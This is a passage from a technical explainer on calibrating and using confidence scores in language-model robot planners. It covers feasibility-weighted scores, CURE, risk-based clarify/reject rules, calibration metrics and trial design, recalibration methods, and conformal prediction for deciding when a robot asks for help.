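Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence is considered. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which measures how well the evidence fits that possibility, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *LaMPP* (2023) used language models to supply priors for robot perception and action. For a household request, feasibility can serve as a rough likelihood, because people seldom ask for something impossible or dangerous.

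### What the product means

Suppose the planner gives the plastic bowl a token score of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, with the rest going to other options. The feasibility scores below are illustrative.

| Option | Token score | Feasibility score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.418 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.021 |

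With a threshold of 0.30, the token scores leave both bowls in the prediction set, so the robot asks. The products leave only the plastic bowl, so the robot acts without asking.

But under SayCan's derivation, the plastic bowl's 0.418 would be the robot's chance of success only if 0.44 were the true probability that this is the right action and 0.95 the true probability that the arm can carry it out. On the Bayesian reading, the danger of the metal bowl is also evidence that the person means the plastic one. If these are the only two possibilities, rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives 0.95 for plastic and 0.05 for metal. The same scores can therefore give the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.42 or 0.95, depending on the assumptions.

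Neither number accounts for a gripper that drops one bowl in five, unless the feasibility score includes that failure rate. Rescaling also hides cases where every option is bad, as it does with option letters.

The builder therefore has to calibrate the product against outcomes. If 100 past actions had products close to 0.42 and 78 of them succeeded, the robot should report about 0.78 for the next action with a similar product. The builder also has to reset the threshold. A threshold of 0.43, chosen for token scores, would accept the plastic bowl at its token score of 0.44 but reject it at its product of 0.418, leaving the robot with no options.

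Multiplying the scores can also count the same doubt twice when one language model supplies both. Suppose uncertainty about whether a bowl is microwave-safe is the only reason the model gives 0.6 both to an option and to the statement that the option is possible and safe. The product is 0.36, although that doubt justifies lowering the score only to 0.6. The product rule requires the second score to be the probability that the action is feasible given that it is the right one, not another general rating of the same option.

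Shared errors can also make the product too high. If the object list describes the metal bowl as plastic, the model might score the option at 0.90 and its feasibility at 0.95. Both scores rely on the same wrong label, so they aren't independent support for the product of 0.855.

When Mullen and Manocha used a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to answer only the feasibility question, the help rate rose by less than 4% on average. But the different model still receives the same object list, including any wrong labels.

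### CURE: estimating several kinds of uncertainty

A low product doesn't show whether the request was unclear or the action was difficult. CURE, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimates these separately. A small Llama model processes the instruction, the scene and the plan, and a neural network uses its activations to estimate two quantities: A, the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, and p, the plan's expected success rate. The researchers train the estimate of p only on clear instructions, so that ambiguity doesn't count against the plan. Random network distillation supplies a third quantity, N, which grows when the task is unlike the training tasks. The total uncertainty is

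$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6A)\,p + 30N$$

For a clear instruction with p = 0.9 and N = 0.002, U is 0.16. If the instruction is ambiguous, with A = 1, U rises to 0.70.

The researchers compared CURE with eight baselines on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. The baselines were KnowNo, IntroPlan (which adds retrieved knowledge to the prompt) and six ways of asking a model for its confidence. One measure was the rank correlation between confidence and success, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The other was a help score, which measures how quickly the overall success rate rises as a person takes over tasks, starting with the most uncertain. It is 0 if the robot hands over tasks at random and 1 if it hands over exactly those it would fail.

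| Method | Kitchen correlation | Kitchen help score | Tabletop correlation | Tabletop help score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, plain question | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| KnowNo's top probability | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| KnowNo × expected success, lowered if ambiguous | 0.43 | 0.50 | – | – |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CURE | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
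| CURE with an extra ambiguity question | 0.47 | 0.55 | – | – |

The third row is the most useful for judging the product rule. There, multiplying KnowNo's probability by the estimated success rate and a penalty for ambiguity raises the kitchen help score from 0.40 to 0.50. Familiarity adds a smaller improvement.

CURE had an advantage over the methods that only ask a model for its confidence, because its networks learned from labelled outcomes on this kind of task. The researchers chose the weights 0.6 and 30 by trying different values in the kitchen setting, so the kitchen results may overstate how well CURE would do elsewhere. They ran everything on a computing server, without a physical robot. They acknowledge that CURE needs new training for new sets of tasks and that its output U, which can exceed 1, isn't calibrated to success rates.

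### Choosing whether to execute, clarify or reject

Sobczak and colleagues use separate scores to choose between different responses. Before planning, a language model compares the instruction with a map of the home and gives three scores from 0 to 1. They cover ambiguity (a), hallucination (h), meaning that something in the instruction isn't on the map, and semantic conflict (c), such as a refrigerator in the wrong room. The overall risk is

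$$R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c$$

The system then applies these rules in order:

1. Reject the instruction if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if a is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, execute if R is at most 0.30, clarify if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher.

The limits on individual scores matter because a weighted average can hide a serious problem. If the request about the bowls has a = 0.8 and zero for the other scores, R is only 0.24, low enough for the robot to execute the request. The limit on ambiguity makes it ask a question instead. If there is no microwave and h is 0.9, R is 0.36, which would make the robot ask a pointless question. The limit on hallucination makes it reject the request instead.

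With these settings, the overall risk can never cause a rejection. An instruction that passes the individual limits has an R of at most 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, just below 0.70.

On TRUST-NAV, the researchers compared the new system with two simple programs and the two GPT-5.4-mini planners described earlier, one with an object list and one with lookup tools. The new system also uses GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for the three systems that use a language model.

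| Instructions | Number | Risk scores | Object list | Lookup tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 41 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Absent object | 40 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 92.5 |
| Semantic conflict | 30 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Possible, one step | 34 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Possible, several steps | 61 | 72.1 | 93.4 | 78.7 |
| All | 206 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 |

With the risk scores, the planner made 13 more correct decisions than with the object list on instructions that the robot shouldn't execute, but 15 fewer on those it should. This leaves the simpler planner, which uses the object list, ahead by two. Its lead would probably be larger in a home where most requests are possible, because more than half of the instructions in TRUST-NAV are ones the robot shouldn't execute.

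Of the 61 feasible multi-step tasks, the system with risk scores planned only 26 correctly, compared with 49 for the planner with the object list. Caution explains only part of this difference, because the system went ahead with 44 of the tasks and planned 18 of those wrongly.

The three scores also come from the same model that writes the plan. TRUST-NAV assumes the map is correct, so it doesn't test what happens when the robot's perception is wrong.

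### When the physical evidence is wrong

The main objection to feasibility scores is that detectors and value functions are often miscalibrated themselves. SayCan's value functions are a good example. The raw value for picking up an object was generally about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded. Ahn and colleagues therefore stretched this range by hand:

$$\text{feasibility} = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

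This formula turns a raw value of 0.35 into 0.5, but it doesn't ensure that half of such attempts succeed. The researchers also gave placing an object a fixed feasibility of 1.0. For picking, the value function estimated the success of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the robot moved its arm using a different policy, trained to imitate people.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of SayCan's errors to the feasibility scores and the rest to the language model. When they added drawer skills, they treated every drawer task as possible if the robot was next to the drawer. The plans for all 21 drawer requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests, mostly because it failed to open the drawer far enough or close it fully.

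Perception errors can make LAP's object-list check fail, because an object listed by mistake passes the check. In 20 extra scenarios, Mullen and Manocha replaced the correct object list with one written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. In four of them, LLaVA listed objects that weren't there. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The detector-based score helped catch these objects, but the researchers still name perception as the method's main limitation.

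*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a robot planning with a miscalibrated model of its environment will misjudge how well its actions work, while a calibrated model lets it estimate their value accurately.

Even a rough feasibility score can help a robot choose an action. SayCan's hand-adjusted values improved its plans, and if every score is twice as high as it should be, the ranking of the actions stays the same. Rough scores are less helpful when errors differ between skills, since a skill with a fixed score of 1.0 can rank above a better one. They also don't help a robot decide whether to ask, because that depends on the size of the score.

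A better reply is to correct the scores using the robot's own results. Aarya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAPEX*, do this with GPT-6 Astra, which plans an arm's movement as a series of target positions. For each one, the model states the probability that the arm will reach it, assuming it has reached those before. The robot's controller records whether it did, so nobody has to label the data. Before each new attempt at a task, software fits a logistic regression to the earlier results:

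$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi}}$$

Here φ contains the log-odds of the stated probability, along with facts about the movement, such as the gripper's state and where the position comes in the plan. The weights w start at values that leave the stated probability unchanged, then change as results accumulate. The robot follows the plan until a later position has a corrected probability below 0.5, then takes new images and plans again.

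In 360 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks, the full method raised the success rate from 12.5% to 53.6%. This gain can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the method also let the model plan several positions at once and showed it summaries and examples from earlier attempts. The corrected probability is also only the probability of reaching a position, and the gripper can reach the microwave without the bowl.

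A builder could use a similar regression to combine a token score with a feasibility score. The regression would take the logarithms of the two scores as inputs and fit a weight for each from past outcomes, whereas multiplying the scores gives both logarithms the same weight. If the scores largely reflect the same information, the fitted weights can be smaller, which reduces double counting.

Calibration can't separate plastic bowls from shiny metal ones if the detector gives both a score of 0.95 for "plastic". The robot then needs another measurement, such as the bowl's weight once the gripper has lifted it.

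## Measuring calibration in trials

To check whether a planner's confidence score needs correcting, and to correct it, a builder needs a record of trials that pairs the planner's confidence with what happened. How useful the record is depends on choices made before the first trial, such as what counts as success and which requests the robot receives.

### Running the trials

The builder first writes down the event that the confidence should predict. For the request about the bowl, the event could be that the robot puts the bowl the person meant in the microwave within three minutes, without help and with the food still in it. If the request is ambiguous, the person also writes down which bowl they mean before the trial starts and keeps the note where the planner can't read it.

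Without a clear definition of success, people can judge the same trial differently. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two considered this a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else judge the trials, which makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

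The builder also has to choose when to record the confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, mostly used the confidence before the first action, when a warning can still prevent an accident. Once the bowl is in the gripper, success is easier to predict because the robot has already completed the grasp. Confidence recorded later in a task needs separate analysis.

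The requests should come in the proportions that the robot will meet in use, for example as a random sample from a log of real requests. *SentryVLA* (2026) instead collected 20 successful and 20 failed attempts at each of six tasks. These attempts can test how well a score ranks attempts but not whether it is calibrated, because the researchers fixed the success rate at 50%. Suppose a robot succeeds at 75% of requests overall and at 90% of those given a confidence of 0.9. Balancing successes and failures reduces the odds of success in the 0.9 group from 9:1 to 3:1, so only 75% of that group succeed in the balanced sample, and a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9 looks too high.

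The confidence score should not decide which trials go ahead. If the robot stops to ask whenever its confidence is below 0.6, the record contains no unaided outcomes for those cases, so nobody can tell whether the low scores were right. For evaluation, Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any stopping rule that uses the score, or correcting for its effect. With the rule off, a kitchen robot will attempt actions it would normally ask about, so the builder should make mistakes harmless, for example by unplugging the microwave.

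Whoever labels the outcomes shouldn't see the confidence scores. It also helps to have someone else check the labels. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), people who had not run the robot evaluations checked the scoring, and the researchers updated the scoring of five trials as a result.

A model can label trials more cheaply than a person, but its errors can make a well-calibrated planner look miscalibrated. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a vision-language model to judge from video frames whether a robot completed its task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a familiar type of robot and 78.2% on labs and robots outside its robot-specific training data. Suppose a planner gives 0.95 confidence to actions that succeed 95% of the time, and the judge is equally accurate on successes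 and failures. The judge's labels would then show a success rate of about 91% on the familiar robot and 75% on the unfamiliar labs and robots. In the unfamiliar settings, labelling errors alone would make the planner look about 20 points overconfident.

Some outcomes aren't visible. A person who labelled 200 community videos for Chen found 65 of them too ambiguous to judge. A builder should keep "unclear" as a label and calculate the success rate twice, counting all the unclear trials first as successes and then as failures. If the two rates are far apart, the trials need a better camera angle or an observer in the room.

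The last step before analysis is to divide the trials into one set for fitting any correction and another for testing it. All the trials from a given kitchen should go in the same set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session. If trials from one kitchen are in both sets, the test shows how well the correction works in kitchens the builder has already measured, and it may work less well in a new one.

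### Reading the results of 200 trials

Suppose a builder follows this procedure for 200 trials, then groups them by the planner's confidence. The numbers are invented.

| Mean confidence | Trials | Successes | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| All: 0.825 | 200 | 132 | 0.66 | 0.165 |

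A reliability diagram plots these groups, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated planner's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three points here lie below it, so the planner is overconfident at every level. The diagram can mislead if it doesn't show how many trials each point represents, since a point for 3 trials looks the same as one for 300.

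Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of trials. For groups k with nₖ trials out of N,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \, \big|\text{success rate}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|$$

Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.165.

ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so a planner whose confidence is 0.165 too low gets the same result as one whose confidence is 0.165 too high, although only the second is likely to damage an oven. ECE also ignores discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. In simulation, *VLAConf* was compared with a baseline that gave every attempt the same confidence, the success rate in an earlier set of attempts. The baseline had an ECE of 0.017, better than VLAConf's 0.062, even though it couldn't tell successes from failures at all.

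The result also depends on how the analyst groups the trials. Suppose 100 trials have a confidence of 0.9, another 100 have 0.7, and 80 trials in each set succeed. Treating the sets as two groups gives an ECE of 0.10. Combining them gives an ECE of zero, because the mean confidence and success rate are both 0.80. Trying several groupings and reporting the best one can therefore make a planner look much better calibrated than it is. Zollo and Zemel mainly used 12 groups with equal numbers of trials, while Chen used ten equally wide ranges of confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that such choices can change which method ranks first. The builder should choose the grouping rule before seeing any outcomes and report whether other reasonable rules change the conclusion.

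Using too many groups makes ECE too high, because each group has too few trials to measure its success rate accurately. If every action has a confidence of 0.75 and a true success rate of 0.75, the ECE should be zero. But in a group of ten such trials, the observed success rate differs from 0.75 by 0.11 on average, just by chance. Splitting 200 of these trials into 20 groups of ten therefore gives an expected ECE of 0.11.

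### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A success at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a failure adds 0.9025. A planner minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability of success. If every trial in the table has exactly its group's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.2385.

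The score combines calibration with discrimination, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Write sₖ for the success rate in group k, cₖ for its confidence and s for the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - s_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - s)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{s(1-s)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

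Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the robot succeeds. For the table,

$$0.2385 = 0.0300 - 0.0159 + 0.2244$$

If the planner had given a confidence of 0.66 every time, reliability and resolution would both be zero, and the Brier score would be 0.2244, which is lower (better) than its actual score. The planner can partly tell easy requests from hard ones, but its overconfidence raises the score by more than this ability lowers it.

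Comparing Brier scores between tasks can be misleading, because the score's uncertainty term is small for a task that nearly always succeeds. The table below shows this for VLAConf's 151 trials on a physical arm. The last column gives the score for a constant confidence equal to the task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
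| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The cup task has by far the best Brier score, mainly because the robot rarely fails at it. The model's confidence did not beat a constant for each task on any of the three tasks, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the constants use the results of the same trials. Over all 151 trials, VLAConf's average score was 0.158, better than the 0.182 for one constant shared by all the tasks, so its confidence did reflect which tasks were harder. A household robot also needs to predict which attempts at the same task will fail.

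A related score, negative log-likelihood, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A failure at a confidence of 0.95 scores 3.0, one at 0.999 scores 6.9, and one at 1 makes the score infinite. The heavier penalty may suit a robot that can do serious damage, but a few mislabelled trials can dominate the result.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. In the table of 200 trials, there are 132 successes and 68 failures, which make 8,976 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 3,960 pairs, and the two are tied in 3,516. Counting each tie as half,

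$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{3960 + 0.5 \times 3516}{8976} = 0.64$$

This is only somewhat better than guessing. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC can't detect overconfidence. Some robotics papers call this kind of result "calibration". *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures calibration mainly by the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its success rate. The earlier planner, which reports 0.99 before every success and 0.95 before every failure, would score very well on that measure.

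### How many trials a claim needs

The 120 trials at a confidence of 0.95 had a success rate of 0.75. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{120}} = 0.75 \pm 0.08$$

The interval runs from 0.67 to 0.83, so 120 trials are enough to show that 0.95 was too high, but not to show whether the right figure is 0.70 or 0.80.

This formula breaks down when every trial succeeds, because the interval then has no width. For a success rate p from n trials, the Wilson interval avoids the problem:

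$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists Wilson intervals for ten robot trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.72, and five successes with a rate anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. For the 30 trials at a confidence of 0.45 in the table, the interval is 0.25 to 0.58, so the planner may be well calibrated at that level, or its confidence may be off by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

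Ten trials is nevertheless common in robotics. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers about multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 that included an experiment on a real robot, 19 never gave the number of trials. Among those that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also found that papers in this field typically report 10 to 20 trials per condition, without confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to draw conclusions about individual tasks, which gives a confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points when the success rate is 50%.

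A builder who wants 100 trials at each confidence level needs many more in total. Only 15% of the trials in the table had a confidence near 0.45, so getting 100 of them would take about 670 trials. Automated testing makes this more practical. Abuelsamen cites a system that ran about 850 trials on a robot arm in 24 hours, with three human interventions. A kitchen task takes longer to reset, since someone may have to clean up spilled soup.

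An owner may want a stronger claim, such as that the robot succeeds at least 95% of the time when its confidence is above some level. If the true success rate were only 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The builder needs enough successes to make that chance less than 5%:

$$0.95^{58} = 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} = 0.048$$

So it takes 59 trials without a failure to support the claim at 95% statistical confidence. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, not the planner's confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 93 trials. The builder must fix the number of trials in advance, because even a much worse robot would eventually succeed 59 times in a row if the count restarted after each failure.

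*Physical AI* uses a slightly stricter, two-sided bound, which gives 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. By that standard, the 95% claim requires 72 trials without a failure. Even a robot with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

Comparing two planners takes even more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each planner. Comparing two confidence scores for the same planner is easier, because the builder can record both scores in every trial and test them against the same outcomes.

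All these numbers hold only for independent trials, and ten trials in the same kitchen usually aren't independent. If each kitchen has m trials, and outcomes in the same kitchen have a correlation of ρ, then N trials provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten trials in each of 20 kitchens and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 trials count as about 105 independent trials.

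A builder can get a confidence interval for ECE and the other measures by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the trials with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this thousands of times. If several trials share a kitchen, the builder should draw whole kitchens instead of single trials, keeping all the trials from each kitchen together.

### Correcting the confidence

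Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with one that fits past outcomes better. Three common methods differ in how freely they can change the confidences. Two of them work on the log-odds of the confidence c, ℓ = ln(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 when c is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it.

Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on option letters, here means dividing the log-odds by T:

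$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell/T}}$$

A T above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away from 0.5. Chen's video judge uses a T of 0.9, which makes its probabilities slightly more extreme.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell + b)}}$$

The shift lets it lower every confidence, including those already below 0.5. Zollo and Zemel use a version that takes the raw confidence instead of its log-odds.

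Isotonic regression fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula. It picks the best fit that never decreases as the stated confidence rises. If a group with higher confidence succeeded less often than the group below it, the method merges them and gives both the same value.

The next table shows the three methods applied to the 200 trials. The best-fitting values are T = 2.67 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.45 and b = −0.20 for Platt scaling.

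| Stated confidence | Observed success rate | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ECE: 0.165 | – | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0 |

Temperature scaling corrects the two higher levels almost exactly but moves the lowest one the wrong way, from 0.45 to 0.48, because it can only pull it towards 0.5. Isotonic regression appears perfect because it has copied the success rates. Its performance on new trials is still unknown, so the builder has to calculate the ECE on the trials set aside for testing. With only a hundred or so trials to fit, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice because isotonic regression is freer to fit chance variation. Isotonic regression works better with many hundreds of trials.

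None of the three methods can distinguish a success from a failure when both have the same stated confidence. The 120 trials at 0.95 include 90 successes and 30 failures, and each method gives all 120 a new confidence of about 0.75. If the robot acts whenever its confidence is at least 0.70, it still acts in all 120 trials and fails in 30. The AUROC stays at 0.64 in all three columns. In the Brier decomposition, isotonic regression reduces the reliability term from 0.03 to zero on these trials but leaves the resolution term at 0.0159.

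Lin and colleagues found the same limit with a language-model agent that answered 300 questions by searching for information. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.125 to 0.028, but the AUROC stayed at 0.59. They also found that a standard bootstrap understated the uncertainty in the calibration error after correction. Refitting the correction in each bootstrap sample made the intervals about twice as wide.

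Separate corrections can help when parts of a system make different errors. Two of the four models that Zollo and Zemel studied, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, output separate tokens for each dimension of an arm's motion, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. In these models, calibration error varied by a factor of up to two between dimensions. Fitting Platt scaling to each dimension separately reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single correction. They tested this on simulated tasks, randomly dividing the trials 1,000 times into 20% for fitting and 80% for testing. A builder could similarly fit one correction per skill, so that a poor record at opening drawers doesn't lower the confidence in picking up cups, but each skill would need enough trials of its own.

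### Failures that an average hides

A group of trials with the same confidence can contain different kinds of requests. Suppose 20 of the 120 trials at 0.95 involved an object that wasn't in the kitchen, such as a microwave. The robot can't complete those tasks, so all 90 successes came from the other 100.

| Requests with a stated confidence of 0.95 | Trials | Success rate | Error before correction | Error after correction to 0.75 |
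|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed objects present | 100 | 0.90 | 0.05 too high | 0.15 too low |
| Needed object absent | 20 | 0.00 | 0.95 too high | 0.75 too high |
| Together | 120 | 0.75 | 0.20 too high | 0 |

The corrected confidence matches the average success rate exactly but is wrong for both kinds of request, and for ordinary requests it is less accurate than the original. Whether it matches the average also depends on the mix of requests. In a home where only 1 in 20 of these requests involves an absent object, the success rate would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the corrected confidence of 0.75 would be too low even on average.

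The builder should therefore make a separate table for each kind of request where calibration is likely to differ, such as those involving absent objects, ambiguous instructions, closed doors, and shiny or transparent containers. Ideally, the builder chooses these groups before the trials, because someone who tests 20 groups afterwards at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look miscalibrated by chance.

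Rare groups need extra trials. If 5% of requests involve an absent object, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. The builder can run another 50 absent-object trials and report them separately, but these requests should still count for 5% of the overall result. The pairs of possible and impossible tasks described earlier are a good source of these trials.

Finding a miscalibrated group helps the robot only if it can recognise the group before acting. Suppose an object-list check flags all 20 impossible requests. The builder can then fit separate corrections for requests that pass and requests that fail, which would give confidences of 0.90 and nearly zero respectively. But if the detector reports a microwave that isn't there, an impossible request to use it passes the check and gets 0.90.

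Changing the robot or room can have a similar effect. Chen's video judge had an ECE of 0.032 on the familiar type of robot but 0.148 on robots and labs that weren't in its robot-specific training. Reporting only the first figure would lead owners of other robots to trust its judgements far too much.

### Outcomes that stand in for real ones

Most of the detailed evidence on robot calibration comes from simulation, because measuring calibration takes so many trials. Zollo and Zemel ran 500 simulated trials for each set of ten tasks, and estimate that an equivalent study on hardware would take thousands of runs. Simulated trials help find errors in the analysis and compare scores without hardware runs. They can't establish how often the real robot will succeed, because they leave out things such as sensor noise, delays and hardware faults.

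A policy's success rate can differ greatly between simulation and hardware. Abuelsamen cites a policy that completed a task in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 trials on the real arm. A confidence of 0.12 would have been calibrated in the simulator but 82 points too low on the hardware. Here the low confidence would only have made the robot ask for help too often, but confidence that was too high would make it act when it shouldn't.

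*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to get valid estimates for the real robot. The general idea is to run some of the same cases in both settings and use the differences to correct the simulated results. According to Abuelsamen, this method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when real and simulated outcomes agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

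Another shortcut is to count correct plans as successes, which makes an overconfident planner look less overconfident. Suppose the skills in the example work 86% of the time, as they did in KnowNo's kitchen. The 90 successes at a confidence of 0.95 would then come from about 105 correct plans. Counting all of those plans as successes would raise the success rate at that level from 0.75 to 0.875, and the planner would seem overconfident by 7.5 percentage points instead of 20.

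A separate column recording whether the plan was correct is still useful, because it helps locate the fault. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a list of yes-or-no questions for each trial. In one of their tests, two robot arms had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4. The list shows that nearly all the failures came from picking the pancake up after flipping it, whereas the 17% success rate alone suggests a useless policy.

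Even results from real trials on the right robot can go out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After a reorganisation of the lab, they repeated the test from the same starting positions, and the policy failed all 8 times. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. A builder can therefore run a small fixed set of trials whenever someone moves the robot, replaces a camera or updates the planner, and detect a large change without repeating the whole study.

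## Setting the rule for acting, asking or stopping

Even a well-calibrated confidence doesn't determine what the robot should do. If the planner gives the plastic bowl 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, the builder has to decide whether 0.44 is enough to act on and whether 0.41 is enough to mention the metal bowl to the person. The builder can make both decisions with conformal prediction, which uses past cases in which someone has marked the right action. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described the method in a 2005 book, and Ren and colleagues believe KnowNo was the first system to apply it to planning in language.

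### A threshold from 19 past cases

The builder starts with a set of calibration cases. Each one contains a request, a scene, the planner's lettered options with their probabilities, and a person's note of which option was right. The builder then gives each case a nonconformity score, which is high when the planner gave the right option a low probability:

$$s = 1 - p(\text{right option})$$

Here are invented scores for 19 cases, from smallest to largest: 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.79, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96.

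The robot's owner accepts an error rate ε of 20%. With N cases, the threshold is the score at rank

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.8 \rceil = 16$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The 16th smallest score is 0.79. From then on, the robot keeps every option with 1 − p of at most 0.79, which means a probability of at least 0.21. The options it keeps form the prediction set.

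| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| C. Open the microwave door | 0.10 | No |
| D. Put the plastic bowl on the stove | 0.03 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one had remained, it would have acted without asking.

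Using the 16th score as the threshold keeps the right option in the set 80% of the time. If the new case and the 19 old ones come from the same source, the new case is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked by score. It has a 16 in 20 chance of landing in one of the lowest 16, and then its score is no higher than the threshold, so the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the planner's probabilities aren't calibrated or even sensible. Poor probabilities lead to a low cut-off, large sets and many questions, but they don't change the 80% rate.

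The same 19 cases give different cut-offs for other error rates.

| Accepted error rate | Rank | Lowest probability kept | Options left for the bowl request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12th | 0.51 | None |
| 30% | 14th | 0.38 | A, B |
| 20% | 16th | 0.21 | A, B |
| 10% | 18th | 0.09 | A, B, C |
| 5% | 19th | 0.04 | A, B, C |
| 4% | 20th, which doesn't exist | 0 | All five |

In the first row, accepting more errors raises the cut-off to 0.51. Neither bowl reaches it, so the set is empty. KnowNo asks for help whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option, including when it is empty. In the last row, 19 cases are too few to set a cut-off for a 1% error rate, which needs at least 99.

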